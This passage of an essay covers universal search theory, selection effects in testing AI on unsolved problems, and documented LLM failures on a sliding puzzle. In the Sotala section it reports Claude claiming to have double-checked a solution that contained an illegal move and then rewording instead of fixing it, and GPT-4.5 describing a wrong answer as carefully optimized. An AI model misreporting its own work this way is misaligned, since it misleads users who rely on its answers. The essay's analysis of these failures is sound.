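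The guarantee even covers programs that nobody has discovered. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and researchers knew a method whose time grows like n²·⁸¹. Nobody knew whether a method exists that needs only about n² log n steps. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already matches it to within a factor of 5 and the two constants. Levin's search doesn't help here because it has to check every candidate product, and Hutter knew of no check faster than the n² log n multiplication itself.

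But the exponential growth has only moved into the constants c and d. The constant c is more than 40 × 2ᵐ⁺¹, where m is the number of bits in the proof that p is correct and fast. For a proof of 100 bits, far shorter than any realistic one, that is over 10³² steps, which would take three million billion years at a billion steps a second. The constant d also grows exponentially with the combined length of the program and its time limit. Hutter calls his estimates of both constants tremendous, and *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes the new additive constant as even larger than the multiplier it replaced.

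Like the machine that first builds a special chip, the solver spends this constant time once for each input, however large the input is. This helps when inputs can be arbitrarily large, but not in a test that lasts an afternoon. Hutter also says the theorem is useless for poorly specified problems.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Both methods start over with every problem. After Levin's search has solved a hundred problems, the full factor of 2ˡ still applies to the next one, even if it differs only slightly from the last. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, permanently stores each successful program. For a new task, it spends half its time on programs that continue the most recent successful one and the other half on fresh programs. Either kind can call stored code, or copy it and edit the copy. A program that would take 40 bits to write from scratch may need only 10 if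 the other 30 describe something already in storage.

OOPS gives each program a probability P, which replaces the 2⁻ˡ in Levin's search. It finds a program that solves the task in k steps within 8k/P steps, apart from some hardware overhead. One factor of 2 comes from splitting the time between old and new programs, another from doubling the time limits, and a third from restoring the memory after each failed attempt. So OOPS is not much slower than the best possible search that starts from the same probabilities. Its search time depends mainly on how high P is for the program that the task needs.

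Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. He gave OOPS 71 basic instructions, including one for moving a disk, and ran it on a personal computer. Without earlier training, it didn't get beyond three disks within a week. He then added instructions for writing a 1 and a 2, and started again with an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos. After about 0.3 days, OOPS found a short recursive program, meaning one that calls itself, that did this for every n. OOPS then moved on to the Hanoi puzzle, and on about the third day of the whole run it found a program that solved the puzzle for one, two and three disks. The program turned out to work for any number of disks, and by the end of the fourth day OOPS had solved every case up to 30.

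The final program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of the instructions in the earlier ones-and-twos program, and the other seven solve the Towers of Hanoi. Schmidhuber calculates that the earlier program made the search about a thousand times faster, and that without it the search would have taken several years.

A tester who saw only the first week would have reported that OOPS cannot solve the puzzle with four disks. Both runs used the same search procedure, the same machine and nearly all the same instructions. Schmidhuber attributed the failure to initial probabilities that did not favour the right program strongly enough.

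Schmidhuber's Hanoi experiment is more an illustration than a test, because he says he needed an example in which OOPS would profit from experience. He also adjusted the starting probabilities by hand to favour the instructions for each task. He notes that, with hindsight, he could have removed all but the seven instructions in the Hanoi solver. The solver's probability would then have been about one in a million, and OOPS could have solved ten disks within an hour without any training. A program's length, and therefore the search time, depends heavily on the programming language.

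OOPS also needs somebody to supply the easier tasks in a helpful order, and a badly chosen sequence can take longer than the final task alone. The search time still grows exponentially with the length of whatever part of a solution is new. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limits of speed, might take a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. If the new part were 300 bits long, or 38 characters, the computer would still not have found it after centuries.

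### A language model as a universal solver

In the 1980s, Solomonoff suggested that experience could shorten the descriptions of useful programs. To use experience this way, a solver must assign probabilities to possible solutions and revise them based on past data. Achille and Soatto argue that language models now do roughly this, and they reformulate the theory of universal search in terms of these models.

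They treat a model that writes a chain of thought as a system that moves at random from one state to the next. The state is the model's internal activity after it has read the text so far, and each new token is a step. A chain of thought is one of many possible paths, and the model gives each a probability. A solution is a path that ends in an answer that passes the check.

Achille and Soatto use a password-like problem to show that the length of a successful path is a bad measure of the work involved. Suppose a function f is easy to compute, but the only way to find an n-bit input x that gives a particular output is to try every possible input. A deterministic machine may have to go through 2ⁿ candidates. Another machine guesses the first k bits at random and tries all the possibilities for the rest. Its successful runs take only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, but only one run in 2ᵏ succeeds, so finding x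 still takes about 2ⁿ steps on average.

Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a path by its probability. They call the smallest value over all successful paths the proper time of the task. If a model solves a problem with a chain of 1,000 tokens that it writes once in a million attempts, the proper time is at most a billion tokens. In the password example, the proper time is 2ⁿ no matter how many bits the machine guesses.

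A computer can find a solution in about as many steps as the proper time, up to a small factor, by keeping many unfinished chains open and always extending the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. This gives the same kind of bound as Levin's, with a program's probability in place of 2⁻ˡ. For any other solver A, the combined system needs at most A's running time, multiplied by the overhead of simulating A and divided by the probability that the model proposes A.

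The universal solver in this theorem is the model together with the search. Achille and Soatto stress that a language model on its own is not an optimal solver, because a single chain may run indefinitely. Even finishing each chain and retrying after each failure can take infinitely long on average, since a few extremely long chains can dominate the total. Stopping attempts at suitably chosen limits and restarting comes close to the best possible time. A model could do without search only if it learned to predict both how likely an approach is to succeed and how long it will take.

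The journal version, published in March 2026, adds that the construction works only if the solver can restart or undo its attempts. Running code in a sealed environment and working with a proof checker both meet this condition. Keeping many chains open can also take a lot of memory, but restarting them instead avoids this.

When someone judges a failure, the system being tested therefore includes the number of attempts and how they are managed. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries of 1,000 tokens each, a tester who allows one try will almost certainly record a failure, while one with a checker and a budget of 50 million tokens, enough for 50,000 tries, will almost certainly record a success.

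### What past data can save

Achille and Soatto's central theorem concerns how much faster training can make the search. A path with probability 1 in 1,024 has a description length of 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and in general the length in bits is −log₂ of the probability. Let ℓ(h) be this length for the solution path h before the model has seen a set of data D, and ℓ(h|D) the length afterwards. The difference is the algorithmic information that the data share with the solution, as measured by this model:

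I(h : D) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D).

The theorem is that log₂ of the speed-up equals I(h : D), so each bit the data save halves the search time. The proof takes one line, as Achille and Soatto note, because proper time is length divided by probability and the length of the path stays the same. The harder part was showing that proper time is the right quantity. To find the best speed-up any model could get from the data, they replace the model's description lengths with the lengths of the shortest possible programs.

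For the 40-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, a search from scratch may need 10¹⁵ steps, or 13 days. If past data save 30 of the 40 bits, the search falls to 2¹⁰ × 1,000, or about a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second at the same speed. The whole gain comes from finding the program sooner, since it still takes 1,000 steps to run.

Savings of this kind come from parts that many solutions share. If a procedure recurs in successful programs, a solver can give it a short name, which makes every later program that uses it shorter and easier to find. Mathematicians do the same when they turn a frequent sequence of steps into a named theorem. A prompt shortens the search in the same way as training data, and a prompt that spells out the whole plan removes the need to search. By the formula, a hint that contributes 10 relevant bits makes the search about a thousand times faster, so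 an hour becomes three and a half seconds.

The complexity of the data's source also limits how much the data can speed up the search. If a process q produces the training data and the new task independently of each other, the data can help with the task only by providing information about q. The logarithm of the speed-up therefore cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that describes q. For a process with a 30-bit description, no amount of data can speed up the search by more than a factor of about a billion. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the source of the data is complex, contrary to the common view that simplicity makes learning easier. But the theorem sets only an upper limit on the speed-up, which is higher for more complex sources. If a complex source produces tasks that share almost nothing, the data will barely speed up the search.

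### Training time against thinking time

How quickly the gain approaches its limit depends on the data. Achille and Soatto assume a version of Hilberg's law, an observation about natural language. It holds that the information which one stretch of text shares with the next grows like a power nᵝ of their length n, with β between 0 and 1. If solutions and training data both follow this law, then after training on n tokens the logarithm of the speed-up for a solution of T tokens is approximately

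Tᵝ − βT / n¹⁻ᵝ.

The first term is the most bits that training can save. It grows with T, so training helps more with long solutions than with short ones, which a solver could have found quickly anyway. The second term is the shortfall from having only n tokens of training data. If β = 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic, and the solution is 10,000 tokens long, training can save at most 100 bits. A million training tokens save 95 bits, and a hundred million save 99.5. The hundredfold increase in data saves only 4.5 more bits, but this makes the search more than twenty times faster.

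Achille and Soatto regard this result as a strong theoretical justification for a pattern in real reasoning models, whose performance improves as a power of the time spent on training and thinking. The justification assumes, among other things, that chains of thought follow the same law as ordinary text and that a model recognises and stores each useful fact the first time it appears. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that real models need to see a fact several times, and that facts needed for expert questions may be very rare in general training text. The formula is more useful for showing the shape of the relationship between time and performance than for calculating how much training a given problem requires.

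### Accuracy through brute force

A solver with a checker and unlimited time can run Levin's search and eventually solve every problem that has a solution, without learning anything about the problems. Achille and Soatto call this the savant regime and warn that scaling could lead towards it. A larger model with more computation may score higher because it searches more, while learning less that would help it reason faster on new tasks.

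How much a model must learn depends on its time budget. Without training, the search for the 40-bit program takes about 10¹⁵ steps. To find it within a million steps, a model must have learned enough to save about 30 bits. With a budget of 10¹² steps it needs to save only 10, and with 10¹⁵ it needs to save none. Three models could therefore all score perfectly even though the slowest took a billion times as long as the fastest. Achille and Soatto therefore want people to measure success per unit of time or computation, and suggest that training should penalise slow solutions.

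The argument shows how little a model has to learn, but a model with a large budget may still learn a lot of useful structure from its data. No budget is large enough to find a solution of hundreds of bits by pure brute force. The warning applies best to problems that a modest amount of extra search can solve.

If a model with a good search procedure fails within a million steps on the example above, it lacked some of the 30 bits, but a tester can't tell how many from that failure alone. The model may have lacked two, in which case four times the budget would have been enough, or all 30. The tester learns more by raising the budget in stages and recording where success begins.

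### Short statements and long searches

All the guarantees for Levin's search and for language models require a checker. Achille and Soatto call this setting "admittedly narrow", because in most real problems the solver also has to learn what counts as a good answer. When answers receive a score instead of a pass or fail, further search might always find a better one. The solver then has to forecast how much the score would improve with more work, so that it can stop when the expected gain no longer justifies the extra work.

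The formulas also can't predict how long an unsolved problem will take. No program can compute the length of the shortest program for every task. Writing a program for a task shows that its length is enough, but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists. Kt, which includes running time, is computable, but the obvious way to compute it is to run the universal search, which finds the solution in the process. A researcher who already knows the solution can at least compute the probability a given model assigns to it, but has no such value to put into the formula when the solution is unknown.

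The length of the problem statement is a poor guide to search time, although a simple question does have a simple answer in one narrow sense. For any checkable problem with a solution, a short program can find one by using the checker to test every candidate in order. If the checker takes 200 bits and the lines that generate candidates take 100, the program takes 300 bits, however long the answer is. But it may run for longer than the age of the universe. In the password problem, the statement fits on one line and a computer can check a guess at once, yet a 100-bit password requires up to 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. Nobody has proved that functions this hard to reverse exist, though most computer scientists believe they do.

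The answer can also be far longer than the question. One example is the problem of finding how many steps a particular Turing machine takes to stop, given that it does stop. The statement of the problem is hardly longer than the machine's table, and anyone can check an answer by running the machine. If a program could calculate an upper limit on the answer from the length of the statement, it could run any machine up to that limit and conclude that a machine still running would never stop. It could then decide which Turing machines stop, which no program can do, so no program can calculate such a limit.

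A problem with a long statement can also have a short solution. The statement of a task to sort a billion items is a billion items long, but a few lines of code solve it in half a minute. A tester who picks a problem for its short statement therefore controls neither the length of the solution nor the time a solver needs to find it.

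## How was the test problem chosen?

A typical test problem has another property besides its short statement: nobody has solved it yet. That says a good deal about how hard the problem is. *The problem*, a forum discussion of why some famous mathematical questions resist proof, includes a comment with the core of the argument. If problems vary greatly in difficulty, the commenter writes, then failing to solve one is evidence that it is among the harder ones. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

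1. Problems differ in true difficulty.
2. Apparent difficulty is only a rough guide to true difficulty.
3. People and machines have already tried many of the problems. They solved mostly the easier ones, which then dropped off the list of unsolved problems.
4. So a simple-looking problem that is still on the list is probably harder than it looks.

The conclusion is about the problem. What a failure then says about the system depends on how many easier problems the earlier solvers removed.

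### A thousand problems that look equally simple

Suppose 1,000 problems look equally simple. Of these, 900 are simple, and every competent solver solves them. Another 90 are moderately hard, and each earlier attempt at one of them had an independent 50% chance of success. No one can solve the last 10.

Two new systems both solve all the easy problems. The strong one also solves 90% of the moderate problems, while the weak one solves 50%. On the full set, the strong system solves 981 problems and the weak one solves 945.

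Now suppose the tester uses only problems that earlier solvers failed to solve. The first attempt removes all 900 easy problems and about half of the moderate ones. Each later attempt removes about half of the remaining moderate ones, but the ten impossible problems always stay.

| Earlier attempts at each problem | Problems remaining, on average | Share beyond everyone | Strong system's score | Weak system's score |
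|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| One | 55 | 18% | 74% | 41% |
| Three | 21 | 47% | 48% | 26% |
| Ten | 10 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Every row describes the same two systems. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that both are nearly useless, but each solves more than nine in ten of the original problems.

A little filtering makes the two systems easier to tell apart. On the full set, their scores differ by less than 4 points because both solve all the easy problems. Among the problems left after one earlier attempt, the gap is 33 points, and after three attempts it is still 21. After ten, it is less than half a point because nearly all the remaining problems are too hard for both systems.

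One statistical effect here is selection on a variable linked to the outcome. A problem's difficulty causes both earlier and new failures, so a tester who picks problems that earlier attempts failed to solve also selects for new failures.

The other is regression toward the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose the weak system made the first attempt itself and failed on about 55 problems. Its score on those problems is necessarily zero. If it tries them again from scratch, it will solve about 22 of them, or 41%. The system has not changed, though an observer might call this rapid progress. It was unlucky with some of the moderate problems the first time, and it usually won't be unlucky with all of them again.

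Regression toward the mean also affects judgements based on appearance. If apparent and true difficulty have a correlation of 0.5, a problem that looks two standard deviations simpler than average is typically only one standard deviation simpler. The simplest-looking problem in a collection is therefore likely to be harder than it looks, even before anyone has tried it. If people have already tried and failed to solve it, the gap between its apparent and true difficulty is likely to be larger.

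### What one failure says

An observer can judge a failure by comparing how likely each system was to produce it. On a random problem from the full set, the weak system fails 5.5% of the time and the strong one 1.9%, so a failure is 2.9 times as likely from the weak system. If the observer first thought the system equally likely to be weak or strong, one failure should raise the probability that it is weak from 50% to 74%.

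The same calculation gives much smaller numbers for the filtered problems. The last column shows the calculation for a success, which the strong system is more likely to achieve.

| Earlier attempts | A failure is likelier from the weak system by a factor of | Probability of "weak" after one failure, starting from 50% | A success is likelier from the strong system by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
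| None | 2.9 | 74% | 1.04 |
| One | 2.2 | 69% | 1.8 |
| Three | 1.4 | 58% | 1.8 |
| Ten | 1.004 | 50.1% | 1.8 |

A failure on an untouched problem is informative because both systems nearly always succeed there, which also means that a success provides almost no information. On a problem that ten solvers have failed, a success is the informative result. Only the moderate problems can produce one, and the strong system solves 90% of those against the weak system's 50%, which gives the factor of 1.8. A failure there provides almost no information, because it almost always comes from one of the ten problems that neither system could solve.

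In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the mathematician Dan Romik makes a similar point about a real collection of unsolved problems, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published in July 2026. Romik says that the problems' being unsolved is a reliable sign of their difficulty, and that any success on them would credibly demonstrate reasoning comparable to that of professional mathematicians. Failures are much harder to interpret, because even a perfect solver would fail on a substantial share of the problems. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of them, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that its programs could verify. Many of the problems are to find an object with certain properties, and a program can check an object that somebody has found but cannot confirm that none exists.

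Success on a much-tried problem is rare, however, so its value depends on a reliable check. After ten earlier attempts, the strong system solves 0.8% of the remaining problems. If the checker also wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, more than half of the strong system's apparent successes will be false, and the factor drops from 1.8 to about 1.2. Daniel Litt, who also helped select the Epoch AI problems, warns that some checking programs may test a weaker condition than the problem requires, or may have a flaw that a model can exploit. He thinks human review will remain essential.

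None of the failures in the table makes "strong" more likely. The factor for a failure approaches 1 as the number of earlier attempts grows, but stays above 1. An observer who was 90% confident that the system was weak should therefore still be at least 90% confident after it fails on a problem that ten others failed. Every reported failure may have been on an unusually hard problem, but that would not be evidence that the system is capable.

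### Choosing problems because they look hard

A tester can also make a system's score fall without any earlier attempts, by picking problems that show signs of being hard. A total score is the success rate at each level of difficulty, weighted by how common that level is in the test. For the strong system on the full set this gives

0.90 × 100% + 0.09 × 90% + 0.01 × 0% = 98.1%.

If the tester knows enough to pick 10 easy problems, 80 moderate ones and 10 that no one can solve, the strong system scores 82% and the weak system 50%, though their success rates at each level are the same as before.

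Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, tried this with programs that recognise images. One of their collections was CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. They measured a picture's difficulty by how often a range of earlier programs got it wrong. They then built a harder version of the collection from equal numbers of randomly sampled pictures and the most difficult ones available.

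A fairly powerful neural network trained and tested on ordinary pictures scored 77%. The same type of network trained and tested on the harder mix scored 69%. The second network still scored 77% on ordinary pictures, so almost all of the drop came from the choice of test pictures.

A simpler network's score fell from 43% to 27%. After training on the harder mix, it scored 34% on ordinary pictures, so about nine points of the drop came from the network getting worse at the original task. The other seven came from the harder selection of test pictures.

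Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also show how to undo the effect of selection. They took the first network's success rate at each level of difficulty in the harder test and reweighted the rates to match the ordinary mix of difficulties. This predicted a score of 76.4% on ordinary pictures, and the measured score was 76.7%. The method requires the hard items in the test to be a fair sample of all items that difficult. If somebody selected or built them differently, for instance to exploit one program's weaknesses, and nobody knows exactly how this changed the sample, the original score cannot be recovered.

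Reweighting also fails when a whole level of difficulty is missing. In the example, no easy problems remain after one earlier attempt. A tester cannot tell from a system's answers to the 55 problems left whether it would have solved the 900 easy ones, which made up nine tenths of the original set.

People who select problems by how hard they look will also overestimate the difficulty of some, since regression toward the mean implies that the hardest-looking problems are, on average, somewhat easier than they look. Thomas Bloom, the third mathematician on Epoch AI's panel, says the panel chose problems that are probably beyond current techniques, but he stresses that this isn't guaranteed. He writes that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem and discovered this only when somebody found a surprisingly simple proof.

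### Do real problems behave like this?

The example assumes three sharply separate groups of problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined how difficulty varied across 128 mathematical problems, using data from language models that had attempted each one many times. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts, like the chance of tossing only heads, and the data confirmed this. But the average over all the problems improved much more slowly, because a few problems had tiny chances of success and stayed unsolved long after the models had solved the rest.

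*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts. It is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all the problems, where p is the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. In the thousand-problem example, this is 0.09 × (1/2)ᵏ + 0.01 for k ≥ 1.

In a less artificial case, the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 1/(k + 1) of the problems survive k attempts, and the next attempt at a survivor succeeds with probability 1/(k + 2). That probability is 50% for the first attempt, 8% after ten failures and 1% after 98. A problem that has survived k attempts also has an even chance of surviving k + 1 more. The commenter in *The problem* describes the same pattern for research time, where the expected wait for a solution is proportional to how long the problem has been open.

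The unequal value of success and failure doesn't depend on the three groups either. Suppose p is the weak system's chance on each problem, spread evenly as before, and the strong system is as good as three independent tries by the weak one. On an untouched problem, a failure is twice as likely from the weak system, and a success is 1.5 times as likely from the strong one. After ten failed attempts at the weak system's level, these factors become 1.2 and 2.6. So failures become much weaker evidence, though more slowly than in the thousand-problem example, and successes become somewhat stronger evidence.

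These calculations assume that a problem's difficulty is the same for all the solvers. Schaeffer and colleagues measured difficulty for one model at a time, and a different model might have found different problems hard. They also could not tell whether a model's chance of success was zero or just too small to show up in the number of attempts they had.

The Busy Beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is a large-scale case with many different solvers. The goal is to find the longest that a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it stops. To do this, solvers have to determine whether each machine of that size ever stops. The machines are good examples of problems that look alike, because every five-state machine has a table of at most ten entries.

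Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report how a large online collaboration settled the five-state case. General-purpose programs handled all but 13 of the 181,385,789 machines, and each of those 13 needed its own proof. One of them starts repeating itself only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. Standard programs could almost certainly handle a five-state machine that a tester chose at random, but one chosen from the last 13 would be a research project.

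The six-state case is still open. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,094 of about 33 billion machines remained undecided in August 2026. Researchers recognise 18 of these as "Cryptids", machines whose behaviour depends on the answer to a mathematical question they believe is very hard. Known Cryptids therefore make up about one in 61 of the remaining machines, compared with about one in 1.8 billion of the original set.

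One Cryptid, Antihydra, amounts to a question that a schoolchild could follow. A sequence starts at 8, and each number n is followed by 3n/2 if n is even and (3n − 1)/2 if n is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The question is whether, at any point, the sequence will have produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance at far below one in a trillion, but nobody can prove that the answer is no. Blanchard and colleagues call Antihydra one of the smallest open problems in mathematics, measured by the size of the machine, but deliberately avoid calling it the simplest.

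The history of the Busy Beaver problem also shows that a problem nobody has solved yet can still be solvable. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, which the collaboration did in 2024. In 2003 the programmer Georgi Georgiev listed 43 five-state machines that his program could not settle. Better general programs eventually settled 35 of them, and only eight needed individual proofs. The thousand-problem example is exaggerated in this respect, because its last ten problems remain impossible forever.

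The history of mathematics provides a weaker test. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 open. They could not rule out the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same 1% chance of being resolved each year. If that model were right, a conjecture's age would not indicate its difficulty, because one that had been open for two centuries would be as likely to be resolved next year as one posed yesterday.

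But Hisano and Sornette's data do not support this model over its rivals either. They tried three other distributions and found no significant difference in fit. Their list, which came from Wikipedia, also had its own selection effect. They note that a conjecture is likely to become famous enough to be recorded only if it has resisted attempts to settle it or played some notable role, so the list probably left out many conjectures that took a few years or decades to settle. This is like studying only the 21 problems that survive three attempts, without the 900 easy ones, and concluding that problems do not vary much.

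This kind of selection is easy to forget. A 2010 article in *New Scientist* used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, would be settled by 2024. A reader objected that the method used only solved problems. Hisano and Sornette estimated 41%, which is what a rate of 1% a year gives over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only 11% over the remaining 12 years. They say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but they don't show how. By the end of 2024, there was still no accepted solution.

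The person who started the forum discussion had a more basic objection. If "hard" means only that people have tried and failed, then saying that a problem remains unsolved because it is hard explains nothing. That is a fair criticism of the selection argument as an explanation, since it doesn't identify what makes a problem hard. But the argument still gives a prediction whenever problems vary in difficulty. If their chances of being solved on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next attempt will solve half of the untried problems and a twelfth of those that have already been tried ten times without success, whatever makes some problems harder than others.

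### When a failure still counts

The argument works only if people have already tried the problem, and many open problems have had very few attempts. Some of the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are well-known examples. If nobody has seriously tried a problem, it is like a random draw from the thousand, and a failure is again 2.9 times as likely from the weak system. The attempts must also differ from one another, because ten solvers who use the same method and get stuck in the same places remove few more problems than one solver would.

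Often nobody knows how many serious attempts have been made to solve an open problem. *More on AI and math*, a newsletter article, offers two open problems in the mathematics of strategic decisions and reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not solve them. Its author had suggested the problems to people several times over the years but doesn't know how hard they are. We can learn little about the model from its failure if those people worked on the problems seriously, but more if they forgot about them.

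A success also means less on a problem that few people have tried. Some of Epoch AI's problems ask for a result that beats an existing record. Once an AI system beats that record, Epoch AI may keep testing systems against the new one, but by default it will not count those results as official. The new record will usually have received less attention, which makes beating it harder to interpret.

Dos Santos and colleagues built an AI system around Google's Gemini to analyse six-state Busy Beaver machines. It watches a machine run, guesses rules that summarise many steps, and then proves the rules with a proof checker. For eleven undecided machines with no documented analysis, it produced an exact description and a verified proof. Each machine stops if and only if a certain sequence of numbers reaches a certain state. Whether any of the eleven ever stops remains unknown. A test that counted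 only final answers would give the system zero for these machines, although it had turned each one into a precise mathematical question for the first time.

The argument also depends on the assumption that roughly the same problems are hard for earlier solvers and the new system. One participant in the forum discussion suggests that a problem's difficulty depends on the concepts people already have, so a culture with a different mathematical history might find some of our hardest problems trivial. The unit distance problem is a recent, milder example. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI lists AI work on it among the significant contributions that AI systems had made on their own by July 2026. According to Bloom, the solution used deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, in a different field. The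 long history of failures on the problem was evidence about the methods people had tried, but weaker evidence about whether a solver using other methods would fail.

A failure can be strong evidence against a claim that a new system has such unusual strengths. Suppose the makers of the strong system say that it can also solve 90% of the ten problems that were beyond everyone before. If they are right, it should fail on only 10% of the problems that survived ten attempts, whereas the weak system fails on more than 99%. A failure is therefore about ten times as likely from the weak system as from the strong one. The same failure gave almost no evidence about whether a system was strong in the ordinary sense.

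Several failures can also give stronger evidence than one. If each problem has had three earlier attempts, a single failure is only 1.4 times as likely from the weak system, but ten failures in a row, on separate problems from a larger collection with the same mix, are 30 times as likely. If the ten problems share a hidden obstacle, they should count as fewer than ten. If each problem has had ten earlier attempts, repetition hardly helps, because ten failures in a row are only 1.04 times as likely from the weak system.

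Repeated failures are most informative when the tester defines the class of problems by subject, regardless of which ones earlier solvers failed. Suppose a system fails on every scheduling problem in a broad sample, including many that other solvers found easy. Past attempts haven't removed the easy problems from this sample, so selection doesn't explain the failures. In the thousand-problem example, a system that misses ten of the 900 easy problems can't be either the strong system or the weak one, because both solve every easy problem.

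## Judging failures on problems that people find easy

When nobody has solved a problem, a system's failure may be due more to the problem's difficulty than to the system's limitations. This defence is weakest for tasks that ordinary people manage in a few minutes, because their success shows that at least one kind of solver can do them with limited resources. Sotala (2025) collects many failures on such tasks in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* and argues carefully about what they mean. His first example is a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a grid of nine squares.

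| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

A piece can move up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the task is to find the smallest number of moves from start to target. The answer is 15. Sun is at least two moves from its destination, Leaf three, Bell three, Snake two, Star two and Flower three, so at least 15 moves are needed, and an online solver found a sequence of that length.

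Sotala tried five models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Claude wrote several times in its chain of thought that it had double-checked the solution. But its seventh move sent Snake left into a square occupied by Flower, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and reappeared later. When he asked about that move, Claude reworded the description and kept the illegal move. The other four models moved a piece diagonally at some point. They acknowledged the error when he pointed it out, but Grok then did not try to find another solution.

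GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum and described its solution as "carefully reasoned and optimized". No legal solution can have 30 moves, because the number of moves must be odd. If the rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 3, the row and column numbers of all six pieces add up to 22 at the start and 23 at the target, and every legal move changes this total by one.

Claude failed even though it had enough computing power and knowledge to solve the puzzle. The six pieces have only 60,480 possible arrangements, which a computer can search almost at once. When Sotala began by asking Claude in general terms how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle, it named a suitable algorithm. After this small hint about the method, he gave it the same pieces, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves.

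In other examples from the collection, Claude and several GPT models kept asking two or more questions at a time after being told to ask exactly one. OpenAI's o1 lost at noughts and crosses to the same trick repeatedly within one conversation, and once conceded when it was one move from winning. In a story that Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an object that was still in its pocket.

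### Would a later success count?

Sotala is certain that a little training on each task would fix these failures, but he finds them surprising given everything else the models can do. He reasons that if so much training has not taught a model to handle tasks this simple, it probably can't handle the new situations that a general intelligence would have to face. If later models solve every task on his list, he says he will take that as no evidence that they are close to general intelligence, because their developers may have read the list and trained for it.

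Part of this is sound, because a published list is no longer a fair sample of tasks that developers have ignored. But the special training he feared cannot explain the first successes. A reader gave the sliding puzzle to o1, which existed before the essay, and o1 solved it by writing and running a search program. OpenAI's o3 did the same. Another reader tried o4-mini-high on the day of its release, when the essay was about a day old. The model gave the answer 15 and, when asked, a valid list of moves. That reader wondered whether the result counted, since the model had probably run a program too, and noted that it failed to give the simple argument from distances. Sotala replied that anything that gives the right result is a success.

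Sotala happened not to have tried these models on the puzzle, and they solved it because they used a suitable method. But choosing the right method isn't enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search procedure, never ran it, and reported a minimum of 23 moves. Its account was already wrong after the first step, giving five possible positions instead of six.

A list of such failures shows that they occur, but not how often. Suppose a model handles 999 of every 1,000 simple tasks. A user who gives it 5,000 tasks will still collect about five failures, and each may look as baffling as the sliding puzzle. Sotala predicts that models will keep showing puzzling deficiencies in important tasks they haven't been trained for. Unless someone measures the failure rate, almost any system could satisfy that prediction, including one that fails once in a million tasks.

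The person who wrote *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* replied that the evidence at the time could not show whether language models were unable to generalise or merely unreliable and improving, and that many confident predictions about their limits had already failed. Sotala answered that people had also said of each new model that it finally did more than apply stored patterns, and in his view they had been wrong every time.

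### A person working in text

One reader solved the sliding puzzle under roughly a model's conditions, with no pictures and no copying and pasting, and wrote down every thought. The transcript contains many slips. The reader tried to move Star into a square that Leaf occupied, forgot that a piece had already moved, drew a grid with pieces in the wrong places, and once confused the current position with the target. The reader called these ordinary mistakes that a person would normally erase without mentioning. The reader ended with a correct 15-move solution and an argument that no shorter one exists, and was 80% confident in the answer.

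The conditions still favoured the person. As another reader pointed out, someone looking at a screen sees the grid in two dimensions, while a model receives one long line of symbols with markers for the line breaks. People also have a lifetime of experience with solid objects that can't pass through each other. A problem that is easy for people isn't necessarily easy for every solver, so there is still a little truth in the defence that this one is secretly hard. In the transcript, however, the person and the models made similar slips, but the person noticed them and recovered. Claude reported checking its work and missed an error that a glance at the grid would have revealed.

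Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, would not change the overall picture. During the discussion he thought of ways they might, and lowered his confidence to 30% at most. Developers could train a model to go through its instructions one at a time, or to check repeatedly whether anything it has written contradicts what came before. Models often find a mistake once somebody points to it, so routine checking might catch most of the failures on his list.

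### Stored templates and their cost

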